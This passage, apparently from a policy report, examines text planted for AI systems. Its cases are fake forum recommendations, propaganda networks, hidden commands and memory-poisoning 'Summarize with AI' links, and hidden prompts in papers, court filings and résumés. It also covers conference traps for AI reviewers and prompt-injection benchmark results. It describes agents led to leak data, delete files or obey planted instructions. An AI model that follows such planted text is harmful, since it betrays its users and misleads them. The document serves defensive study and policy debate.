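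The researchers altered what the agents received instead of posting anything online, so they could not measure how long a forum's moderators would leave such a comment up. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Exposure also varies by product and subject. Posts by the public made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. An invented roadside assistance service got into most reports, while an invented cryptocurrency got into 30% at most.

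After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that they were already facing such attempts and changed how they moderated. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through one of the agents, with planted text promoting a nonexistent compound. A tenth of the reports recommended it. Someone reading such a report would see only a recommendation with a citation, without the replies that forum readers would see from people who had never heard of the compound.

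### Pages produced in bulk, and propaganda

An author can produce thousands of new pages, each matched to a narrow question, instead of placing text on busy pages. Most of the new pages will attract no human visitors, but a search engine may return one when it has little else on the subject. If several pages repeat the same claim, a model may also treat them as separate sources.

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had few readers and were awkward for people to use, so the nonprofit suspected that they were meant for AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming". Such pages could enter a future model's training data, or an answer engine could retrieve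 them today.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. It had tested 15 claims the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts deliberately invited the false answer. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in an audit of four chatbots, published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. About 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers attributed these cases to "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little.

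The two results are compatible. NewsGuard's questions came closer to a worst case, and a network with millions of pages will sometimes be the only source on an obscure rumour, just as Germain's site was the only source on hot dogs. Neither audit shows that the network has changed what models learn in training, because chatbots that search the web can pick up the same claims from live pages. There is fair evidence that the pages sometimes get into answers, but little that they have broadly changed the models themselves. Retrieval is therefore the more urgent problem for a search engine, and the one it can do something about.

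### Hidden commands and planted memories

Some authors give the model a command, such as to rank their product first, and hide it from visitors. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested this with pages about fictional cameras and other items. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks biased Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two services then in public use. Nestaas and colleagues also found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by planting commands but all lose if everyone does. Commands are not necessarily the strongest tactic. When Jin and colleagues compared methods on home and kitchen products, the one based on injected commands gave uneven results and never matched their imitation reviews.

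In February 2026 Microsoft reported a newer tactic, in which companies put instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button links to an assistant, and the web address contains a ready-written prompt. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so if the assistant saves the instruction, it can affect answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

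The instruction reaches the model as part of the user's own message, so the software treats it as the user's request. Defences that mark web pages as untrusted don't apply to it.

Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and food. The companies were all real businesses, and one was a security vendor. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's. In most of the published examples, the company asks the assistant to treat a site as an authority, but the most aggressive ones insert whole paragraphs of marketing copy, including a list of product features.

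Microsoft traced the companies' method to free tools, including CiteMET, an npm package that supplies ready-made buttons. The tools' promoters describe them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", and plugins let a site owner install the buttons without writing code. Companies in unrelated industries probably used such similar wording because these tools were readily available.

The study counts attempts. It does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an instruction, or whether later recommendations changed. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the reported behaviour in its own Copilot. The sample also came from email, although the buttons are mainly a web feature. The figure of 31 companies is therefore a minimum for how many use the practice, and it does not measure the harm.

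Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, regards the buttons as a continuation of search engine optimization and expects them to become big business. The motive is certainly the same, but a well-written page influences only the answers for which an engine retrieves it, while a planted memory can bias answers that never draw on the company's site. Microsoft compares the result to adware, which stays on a person's device and keeps promoting products. It also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments strangers post there.

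A user can catch the trick by hovering over the button to read the full address, or by checking the assistant's list of saved memories. A platform can detect it more systematically, because the prompt is in the link and tends to contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source".

### Visible, fluent and partly true

A ban on hidden text would catch white-on-white commands and could perhaps extend to prompts buried in links. It would miss the imitation reviews, the hot-dog ranking, the Pravda articles and the sentence about Sol Azteca, all of which anyone can read. Looking for clumsy writing would not catch them either, since the planted snippets in Zhang and colleagues' tests were more fluent, by the usual measures, than ordinary forum posts.

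Some manipulative pages contain no falsehoods. Li and colleagues studied pages rewritten with more of the features that models favour, such as citations, statistics and an authoritative tone. The rewrites kept the original facts and contained no instructions to the model. Good pages have the same features, so a filter that penalized these features would also remove good sources. Even a change of tone can be hard to classify. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a classification of GEO tactics, treats making a sentence more confident as a change of style unless it also strengthens the factual claim.

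Li and colleagues built a defence against these attacks. They trained a ranking model to prefer original pages to rewritten ones, and gave the answering model written advice on judging sources. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 50% to 6%, while the answers kept 94% of their use of legitimate evidence. But the researchers acknowledge that optimization and manipulation work by the same mechanism and differ in intent. Their ranking model detects rewriting but can't detect why a page was rewritten, so it could demote a clinic that hired an editor to make an accurate page easier to quote, as well as a fraudster.

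There is more evidence of intent outside the text than in it. If Sol Azteca were a real restaurant and a happy customer had recommended it in the same 13 words, the comment would belong on the forum. A moderator can check whether the restaurant exists, how old the account is, and whether the account has praised the same business in ten other threads, but the model that reads the comment usually has only the text.

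## Hidden instructions in papers, court filings and job applications, and those used as traps

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The instructions, in white or microscopic type, asked for favourable reviews. By March 2026 the organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had hidden their own instructions in every paper submitted to them and had rejected 497 papers because of what those instructions revealed about reviewers. ICML regards hiding instructions to get favourable reviews as misconduct but considers its own use of the same technique acceptable.

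### Papers that asked for praise

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found. The hidden texts fell into four types.

| Type | What the text told an AI reviewer to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | Write only a favourable review | 10 |
| Accept paper | Recommend acceptance, citing the paper's impact, rigour and novelty | 3 |
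| Combined | Both of the above | 2 |
| Detailed outline | Praise four listed strengths and mention only small, easily fixed weaknesses | 3 |

Many of the hidden instructions were nearly identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, titled *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea to a tweet and a research paper from late 2024, both of which raised it to expose the weakness.

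The true number is probably higher. Lin found no hidden text on four other preprint servers, but authors can put it in the confidential copy they send to a journal and leave it out of the public one. A search of arXiv catches only those who forgot to remove it. Some evidence suggests the trick can work. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden text made no difference when the user had asked the model for critical comments.

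One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers, because many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI and a hidden prompt can affect only those who break that rule. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author with a real grievance of this kind, whose paper was rejected after what looked like an entirely AI-written review. The editors did not bring in another reviewer, and the author began hiding prompts.

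The defence doesn't describe the 18 papers well, though. Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something neutral or plainly wrong, such as a review of a different paper, while these texts all asked for something that would help the author. They would also make poor traps because a glowing review written by a machine looks much like any other glowing review. And a reviewer who uses AI isn't always breaking the rules, since Elsevier bans AI in peer review but Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

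Lin called the practice research misconduct in the first version of the paper, but a "questionable research practice" in the published version. The latter is a lesser category that does not require a finding about intent.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* has said since July 2025 that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a good review from an AI system is scientific misconduct, even though ICML's reviewers were not allowed to use AI that year. It compares this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers may not accept bribes. It accepts hidden prompts meant to detect whether reviewers are using AI. ICML had found a handful of prompts seeking good reviews in papers it had already accepted. It let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but it reported the cases to its board.

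Under ICML's 2025 statement, a prompt's acceptability depends on its purpose, and the statement does not specify who may set a trap. The handbook for NeurIPS, another large AI conference, forbids prompt injection by authors and makes no exception for traps (NeurIPS, 2026). An author who hid a harmless phrase to catch an AI reviewer could cite ICML's wording in their defense but would break the NeurIPS rule.

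### How ICML caught its reviewers

Lin rejects the authors' defence and recommends that journals plant harmless prompts themselves. ICML did so in 2026, and its organizers describe the scheme in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

ICML first let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models altogether and one that let them use a model to understand a paper and polish a review. It assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

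The organizers then compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

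The random draw protects honest reviewers because it has nothing to do with their writing style. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the method, explains why software that looks for a machine-like style is risky: someone who naturally writes that way would be falsely accused every time. If a human review happens to contain *k* phrases from a list of *N*, the chance that the phrase drawn for that paper is among them is at most *k*/*N*. When two phrases are drawn, ICML puts the chance of drawing any given pair at less than one in ten billion. A review containing ten phrases from the list would contain 45 pairs, so its chance of including the right one would be below one in 200 million.

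The small risk of wrongly flagging each review adds up over thousands of reviews, so Rao and colleagues limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one. They count how often any phrase from the list occurs across all the reviews and divide by the length of the list, which gives an upper limit on that probability. If the limit is too high, they set aside the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it. ICML calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for the reviewers under the ban.

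That figure covers only coincidence. A reviewer might also have noticed the hidden text and quoted it to complain, so a person checked every flagged review.

The organizers flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. The heaviest penalty fell on the 398 "reciprocal" reviewers among the 506, whom authors had designated to review in connection with their own submission. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected their co-authors, whether or not they knew how the reviews had been written.

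Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid, especially as people knew about it for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could delete the hidden text or rewrite the answer. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and probably represent the most careless cases. The organizers claim only that the reviewers broke a rule they had accepted, and do not judge the quality of the reviews or the intentions behind them.

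The 80% compliance rate is far higher than the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web study, but the models, file formats and requests all differed. Many of the web instructions told a model to abandon its task, whereas ICML's added two phrases to a review that the model was already writing. When Rao and colleagues used white text to hide an instruction to include an invented citation, the citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. Lin quotes that figure as evidence that hidden prompts are effective, but it measures compliance with a harmless request, not success in raising a score. A model that learned to ignore all such text would block dishonest authors' instructions, but it would also disable conference organizers' traps.

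### A trap mistaken for cheating

NeurIPS adopted a similar scheme for its 2026 meeting, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the hidden text contains instructions for a model to use stock phrases such as "The claims of the paper". The conference bars reviewers from uploading submissions to chatbots, because that breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research.

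Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing, which made some of the prompts visible. Auer assumed the authors had planted them and rejected the first paper. After finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit, Auer withdrew the flag. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to everyone who noticed the prompts and asking them not to penalize the papers, but this reaches only reviewers who write in.

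Auer objects more broadly that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She considers the trap a poor way to address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML scheme and shared its method with NeurIPS, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of pasted-in AI reviews, though neither side offers a survey. The NeurIPS organizers would not discuss their prompts in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the scheme has the statistical protection that ICML's had. It would need such protection because a human reviewer could easily write "The claims of the paper" unprompted.

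A document server that scanned one of these PDFs would be in Auer's position. It would find a concealed instruction to an AI reviewer, but the file might not show whether the author or the conference had put it there. Concealment alone therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove abuse. What the instruction asks for is a better clue, because a request for a stock phrase doesn't help the author.

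It also matters who runs the process. Conference organizers set the rules for reviewing, can hear complaints from people they wrongly accuse, and don't stand to gain if a particular paper is accepted. An author has a direct interest in the result and no authority to test the reviewers. The organizers' authority doesn't answer Auer's complaint about trust, but it explains why ICML can condemn authors' prompts while planting its own.

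### A litigant's "audit" of a court

The same defence failed in a Connecticut court in August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, had used white, three-point type in his motions to instruct any AI system reading them to agree with them and to work towards reversing a clerk's refusal of an earlier request. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed unusual white space in the documents. After the court ordered Elliott to explain, he hid more text in later filings, including jokes and a video link.

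Elliott said that the instructions were an audit to find out whether the court used AI to review filings. He told 404 Media that only two outcomes were possible: either no AI system read the document, or one did and its output revealed this. He left out the possibility that a system would follow the instruction without any visible sign and give the court a slanted summary. Like the arXiv authors, Elliott asked for a favourable result when he could have asked for a harmless phrase.

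Judge Walter Spader did not believe the explanation. According to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), he reasoned that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opposing party, and that both must be able to see what it contains. A hidden message to the court's software resembles a private word with the judge, which the other side can't answer. Because Elliott could have addressed AI systems in visible text, the judge treated the decision to hide the instructions as evidence of a malicious purpose. That inference suits a court, where each side must argue in the open, but it would not suit ICML, whose trap could work only if reviewers overlooked it.

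The attempt had no effect because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, but Spader still held that it was wrong. The state's new court rule on AI requires people to verify an AI system's output but does not mention manipulating its input, so the judge relied on the duty of good faith and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings.

The penalty was mild. Elliott can no longer file electronically and must bring paper copies to the clerk's office, but the case continues, and Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) notes that there was no fine. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Elliott replied that a clerk could still scan pale grey text from a paper filing. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe the decision is the first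 in the US to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that a Brazilian court fined lawyers $16,000 after its own AI system flagged hidden text in their filing. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, treats hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation.

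### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants were hiding text from recruiters before language models did the screening. The best evidence is *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

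More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. The applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience or words from the job advertisement, which can raise a résumé's score in ordinary keyword software as well as in a language model. A filter that looks for instructions would miss nearly all of this. If the hidden skills are real, as some may be, the text does not misrepresent the applicant's abilities, but it still gives the software a different résumé from the one the recruiter reads.

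The 1% figure is approximate. From manual checks, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues estimate the detector's precision at 86%, so roughly 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants may have done nothing wrong. The false positives usually came from decorative text, fragments left by file converters, and odd headers and footers. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would therefore reject some people because of their résumé template. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that their detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But even if 1% of the passed résumés did contain hidden text, which would double the total, a sample of 100 could easily include none of them.

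Other figures vary enormously because they count different things:

| Source of the figure | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, a hiring platform | 1% | Résumés from the first half of 2025 that contained a trick |
| ManpowerGroup, a staffing company | About 10% | Résumés scanned with its AI system that contained hidden text |
| Greenhouse's survey | 41% | US job seekers who admit to using hidden text or prompts |

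The first two figures appear in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. ManpowerGroup's head of data science told The Independent that the share across all its résumés was probably in single digits. The survey, reported by Fortune (2025), counts people rather than documents, so someone who tried the trick once in a hundred applications would still be among the 41%. The document counts are more useful to a platform estimating its workload.

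Applicants who defend the practice say it is fair. Fame Razak, a consultant in London, told the newspaper that if agencies may use AI to screen CVs, applicants may use it too. Razak got five interviews within days of uploading a résumé with hidden praise, though at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. Another applicant went from one interview in about 60 applications to six in about 30. Neither case proves that the hidden text led to the interviews, since the jobs and the timing also changed. Employers owe applicants a fair process, but a successful injection also lowers the rankings of other candidates, who had no part in the employer's decision to use AI.

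### Notices, bot checks and mazes

Outside conferences and courts, people use text written for machines to defend things they own or run. The simplest kind is the notice telling AI companies not to train on a page, and such opt-out notices were common in Khodayari and colleagues' sample. Many owners put them in headers or metadata because software looks for instructions there, so a platform that removed them as hidden text would delete the owners' stated wishes.

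Bot checks in contact forms and job advertisements work like ICML's trap, and so do the traps teachers hide in essay assignments. Lin mentions "Frankenstein" and "banana" as typical words for the essay traps. But these checks rarely have ICML's safeguards. The person filling in the form may never have agreed to avoid AI, and a check that relies on a single fixed word has no measured error rate. Screen readers can also read white text aloud, so a blind student might follow the instruction in good faith and appear to have cheated.

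Some site owners try to waste crawlers' time with links that lead only to more generated pages. Cloudflare has offered its customers a maze of such links, called AI Labyrinth, since March 2025. These mazes usually target scrapers that have ignored a request to stay away. An assistant working for an ordinary visitor could also enter a badly designed maze, and the visitor would then pay for the wasted computing.

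Maintainers of open-source software write notes to coding agents about how to build a project, which files to leave alone or whether the project accepts AI-written contributions. The maintainer decides what goes into the project, so these instructions are legitimate even in a hidden comment. That authority covers only the project, so a maintainer may refuse an agent's patch but has no right to make the agent delete files on a contributor's computer. The same limit applies to the site owners who respond to scrapers with destructive commands.

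Wording can also make defensive text look dangerous. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* includes a report on the security company Tracebit, which placed prompts beside passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud service. The prompts ask for something that AI developers train their models to refuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and an AI agent that has broken in to steal the passwords will often shut down when it reads them. A scanner that judged only the words would rate these prompts among the most alarming text on the service, although the account's owner put them there to stop such break-ins.

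## Whether the task belongs to platforms or to the makers of AI systems

A conference or a court can decide what text enters its own process, but nobody has that control over the open web. There, a platform can remove a planted instruction before any AI system reads it, or a developer can build an AI system that reads the instruction and does no harm. Both approaches cost money, and neither is fully reliable.

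### Why platforms might act

Platforms rely heavily on readers to report bad content, but the people harmed by a planted instruction rarely see it. A resident who hears from an AI assistant that bin collection is free has no reason to suspect a hidden line on the council's page. Unless the platform looks for such text, probably nobody will report it until someone has lost money or data.

Removing one text can also protect many people. Anthropic points out in the system card (a report on a model's tests) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model that an attacker does not need to choose a victim. The same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its instructions while summarizing an inbox. Deleting a planted comment protects every agent that would have read it, including those running on old models that nobody updates. Removing a page from one search engine protects fewer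 agents, because those that use another search engine can still find it.

Platforms also have evidence that a visiting agent lacks. A forum has each account's history, and a registry has each package's raw file and every earlier version.

The last argument is that developers can't promise a complete fix. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reached the same view that month. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

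### How well current systems resist

The best AI systems now resist most known attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the US to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, chosen from entries to public competitions because they worked well across several models. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

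These results are much better than those of a year ago. In November 2025, an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Fable 5.1's rate for ten attempts was 0.7%, though against a different set of attacks. New attacks can raise a model's rate again. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

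Testing against a fixed list of attacks also makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. Anthropic therefore tested Fable 5.1 against automated attackers that had practised on the same coding and computer-use scenarios and could try each one many times. For web browsing, it reused attacks developed against an older model. The extra safeguards included software that checks incoming text for planted instructions and, in the browsing test, a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

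| Fable 5.1's task | Scenarios where an attack succeeded, without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards | Share of attempts that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 0% |

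Anthropic says it designed the coding and computer-use tests to favour the attacker. Outside a test, attackers don't know exactly how their target works, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. In the tests, though, a determined attacker who could practise succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

The coding failures happened because Anthropic's software passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it did this for about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. A user who has chosen a resistant model may therefore be relying on a less resistant one without realizing it.

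Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Cheaper models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's top models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen.

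A platform can't choose which systems read its pages, so it has to consider the weaker ones too. Even a very low failure rate can matter on a busy page. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 roughly one time in a thousand. At that rate, a page that agents visited a million times would produce about a thousand successful attacks. Most planted text is much cruder than the attacks in that test, so the real number would normally be far lower.

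These tests also measure only whether an agent takes a harmful action, not whether it recommends Sol Azteca, the nonexistent restaurant. A model that ignored every planted command could still rely on a planted recommendation, which contains no command. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore weakens the case for platforms to remove planted commands but hardly affects the case for removing false praise.

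### Why developers might have to do the work

A hidden line that tells an agent to email private files doesn't harm a person who reads it. It becomes dangerous only because somebody has built a system that may follow strangers' instructions and has given it access to the files. David C recommends limiting such systems with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. He favours a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's web page could then do only what its owner would let that stranger do. If the remaining risk is too high, David C thinks the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

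Developers will need these limits whatever platforms do, because an attacker can use a web host that ignores complaints, show the harmful version of a page only to AI systems, or send the harmful text by private email. An agent that is safe only when the web is free of such content is therefore not safe enough to release.

Platform action can still help, because the two defences can add to each other. Suppose agents would obey the planted command on 1% of 1,000 hostile pages. If platforms removed half of those pages at random, successful attacks would fall from ten to five. The benefit would be smaller if the pages that got past the platforms' filters were also the ones best able to fool a model, which seems likely when the same skilled attacker wrote them.

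Another worry is that cleaning up the web would let AI developers put off fixing their systems. The history of SQL injection gives this some support. David C recounts that attackers were using the technique from the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that better defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. He is warning developers not to repeat this history, but an opponent of moderation could add that the damage finally forced programmers to change their habits.

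But that lesson came from leaks that harmed the people whose data was exposed, and most of them had not written the faulty software. Developers can also discover weaknesses without leaving fraudulent pages online. The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark came from competitions, and the results let customers compare products. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the success rate of attacks in one test without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Platforms could keep up the pressure on developers by sending them a copy of each attack they remove. The worry about complacency is therefore a better reason for platforms to share the attacks they find than to leave them online.

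The objection about whose interests platforms would serve is harder to answer. If platforms removed text because it confuses AI systems, they would be restricting what people publish partly to make other companies' products work better. Platforms would also have to pay for reviewing the text and hearing appeals, and their mistakes would harm authors.

Some platforms own the AI products they would be protecting. Google runs both a search engine and Gemini, and Microsoft owns Bing, GitHub and LinkedIn as well as Copilot. Such a company has a reason to remove a page that makes its assistant look foolish, even if the page is a joke, and to treat a notice opting out of AI training as manipulation. An independent appeal and a narrower rule would both reduce this conflict of interest. If the rule covered only text that works against an AI system's user, it would normally exclude jokes and training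 notices.

### What Google DeepMind proposes

Researchers at Google DeepMind divide the work between developers, platforms and lawmakers in *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper on how web content can mislead or hijack agents. They describe six kinds of trap, including false facts planted in an agent's memory and misleading summaries that persuade a human supervisor to approve a bad action. Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) lists some earlier experiments the researchers cite. In one set, simple injections in web content took control of agents in up to 86% of scenarios. In another, attacks on an agent's memory succeeded more than 80% of the time, although the attackers altered less than 0.1% of the data.

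The 86% figure is the worst result from older research, so it is a poor guide to a current agent with good safeguards. The memory result matters more for dividing the work between platforms and developers. Because so little bad text is enough, a developer has to find a few false entries among thousands of good ones. A site that knows who submitted each entry may find them more easily.

The researchers want developers to train models on examples of attacks and add several layers of checks that run while an agent is working. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* lists source filters, scanners for incoming content and monitors for the agent's output. The researchers also call for new web standards. Particle News' *DeepMind maps how the open web can hijack AI agents* also lists reputation checks and clear rules on liability.

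Standards and reputation checks would need help from platforms, but they don't necessarily require deleting anything. For example, a forum could mark which words on a page came from its users, and an agent could then give those words less authority. A platform's own filters would also miss some traps. Matija Franklin, one of the researchers, stresses that attackers can chain several traps together or spread them across several agents. If they also spread the pieces over several sites, each platform might see only a harmless fragment.

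### How far the comparisons with malware and spam hold

People who want platforms to act often compare planted text to malware, which platforms block when they find it, or to search spam, which search engines mostly demote.

| | Malware | Search spam | Planted command | Planted praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do harm by itself? | Yes, once it runs on a suitable machine | No, a search engine has to rank it | No, an AI system has to read and obey it | No, an AI system has to repeat it and a person has to believe it |
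| Is the effect predictable? | Mostly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Who is the victim? | The machine's owner | Searchers and honest competitors | The agent's user or operator | The user and honest competitors |
| Is there an innocent use? | Little outside research | Often, since designers hide text for ordinary reasons | Yes, including traps and notes to coding agents | Yes, if the praise is honest |

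Malware, like text written to manipulate AI systems, needs a vulnerable target, since a virus for one operating system does nothing on another. But malware is more predictable, because if it works on one computer, it will generally work on others with the same software. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a break-in reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A platform that tests a suspicious text on one model has therefore learned little about its effect on others.

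Innocent uses are the biggest problem for the malware comparison. A scanner that blocked every command addressed to an AI system would also remove the conference trap, Tracebit's protective prompts and a maintainer's notes on how to build a project. The comparison works best for the narrow group of texts that direct an agent to destroy, steal or pay without authorization from the person it works for. This group includes a file-deleting command that a site owner hides to punish scrapers, even though the owner has a real grievance.

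Planted praise and self-made rankings are comparable to spam because they exploit a system that chooses what people see, and they harm searchers and honest competitors. Treating a command to transfer money as spam is too mild a response, because lowering a page's rank does not protect an agent that reaches the page through a direct link.

Phishing is a closer comparison for those commands. A phishing page is also text that does nothing until a reader believes it, and it fools some readers but not others. Its wording can closely resemble a real bank's. Platforms remove phishing pages anyway, while banks add limits and checks so that one mistake doesn't empty an account. Few people would leave such a page online to teach the bank's customers to be careful. The comparison supports both removal by platforms and restrictions by developers, and it draws attention to what the text is meant to obtain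 from the reader.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

When several parties could prevent the same accident, economists and lawyers can assign the duty to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The idea is associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The cost has to include mistakes, such as removing an innocent page, as well as staff and software. The cheapest cost avoider can differ for each part of a problem, and it changes with where the text appears.

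A forum's software can strip hidden text from every comment when it is posted. This takes little effort and rarely harms honest commenters, who have no reason to post invisible words. Otherwise, every AI developer would have to detect the trick separately, often after an extractor had removed the formatting that showed the text was hidden. The forum also has account histories that help to expose planted praise, but reviewing them is a lot of work for a small forum with volunteer moderators, and even a large forum will miss a patient advertiser with an old account. By contrast, an agent's developer can make a visible command harmless by restricting what the agent may do after reading strangers' comments, and that one restriction works on every forum.

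When a site's owner has planted an instruction on their own page and won't remove it, the host must either leave it up or take the whole site offline, even if the line is only a joke in a footer. Hosts would face this choice often, since site operators had placed about four fifths of the instructions in the main web sample. An AI developer's restrictions work on every site, whether or not the host cooperates, so the developer can deal with most commands more easily. Search engines are an important exception because they already compare and rank pages in bulk. The fraudulent sites that Zscaler found relied on search results to attract agents, so dropping them from those results would leave them with fewer victims and do little harm to anyone honest.

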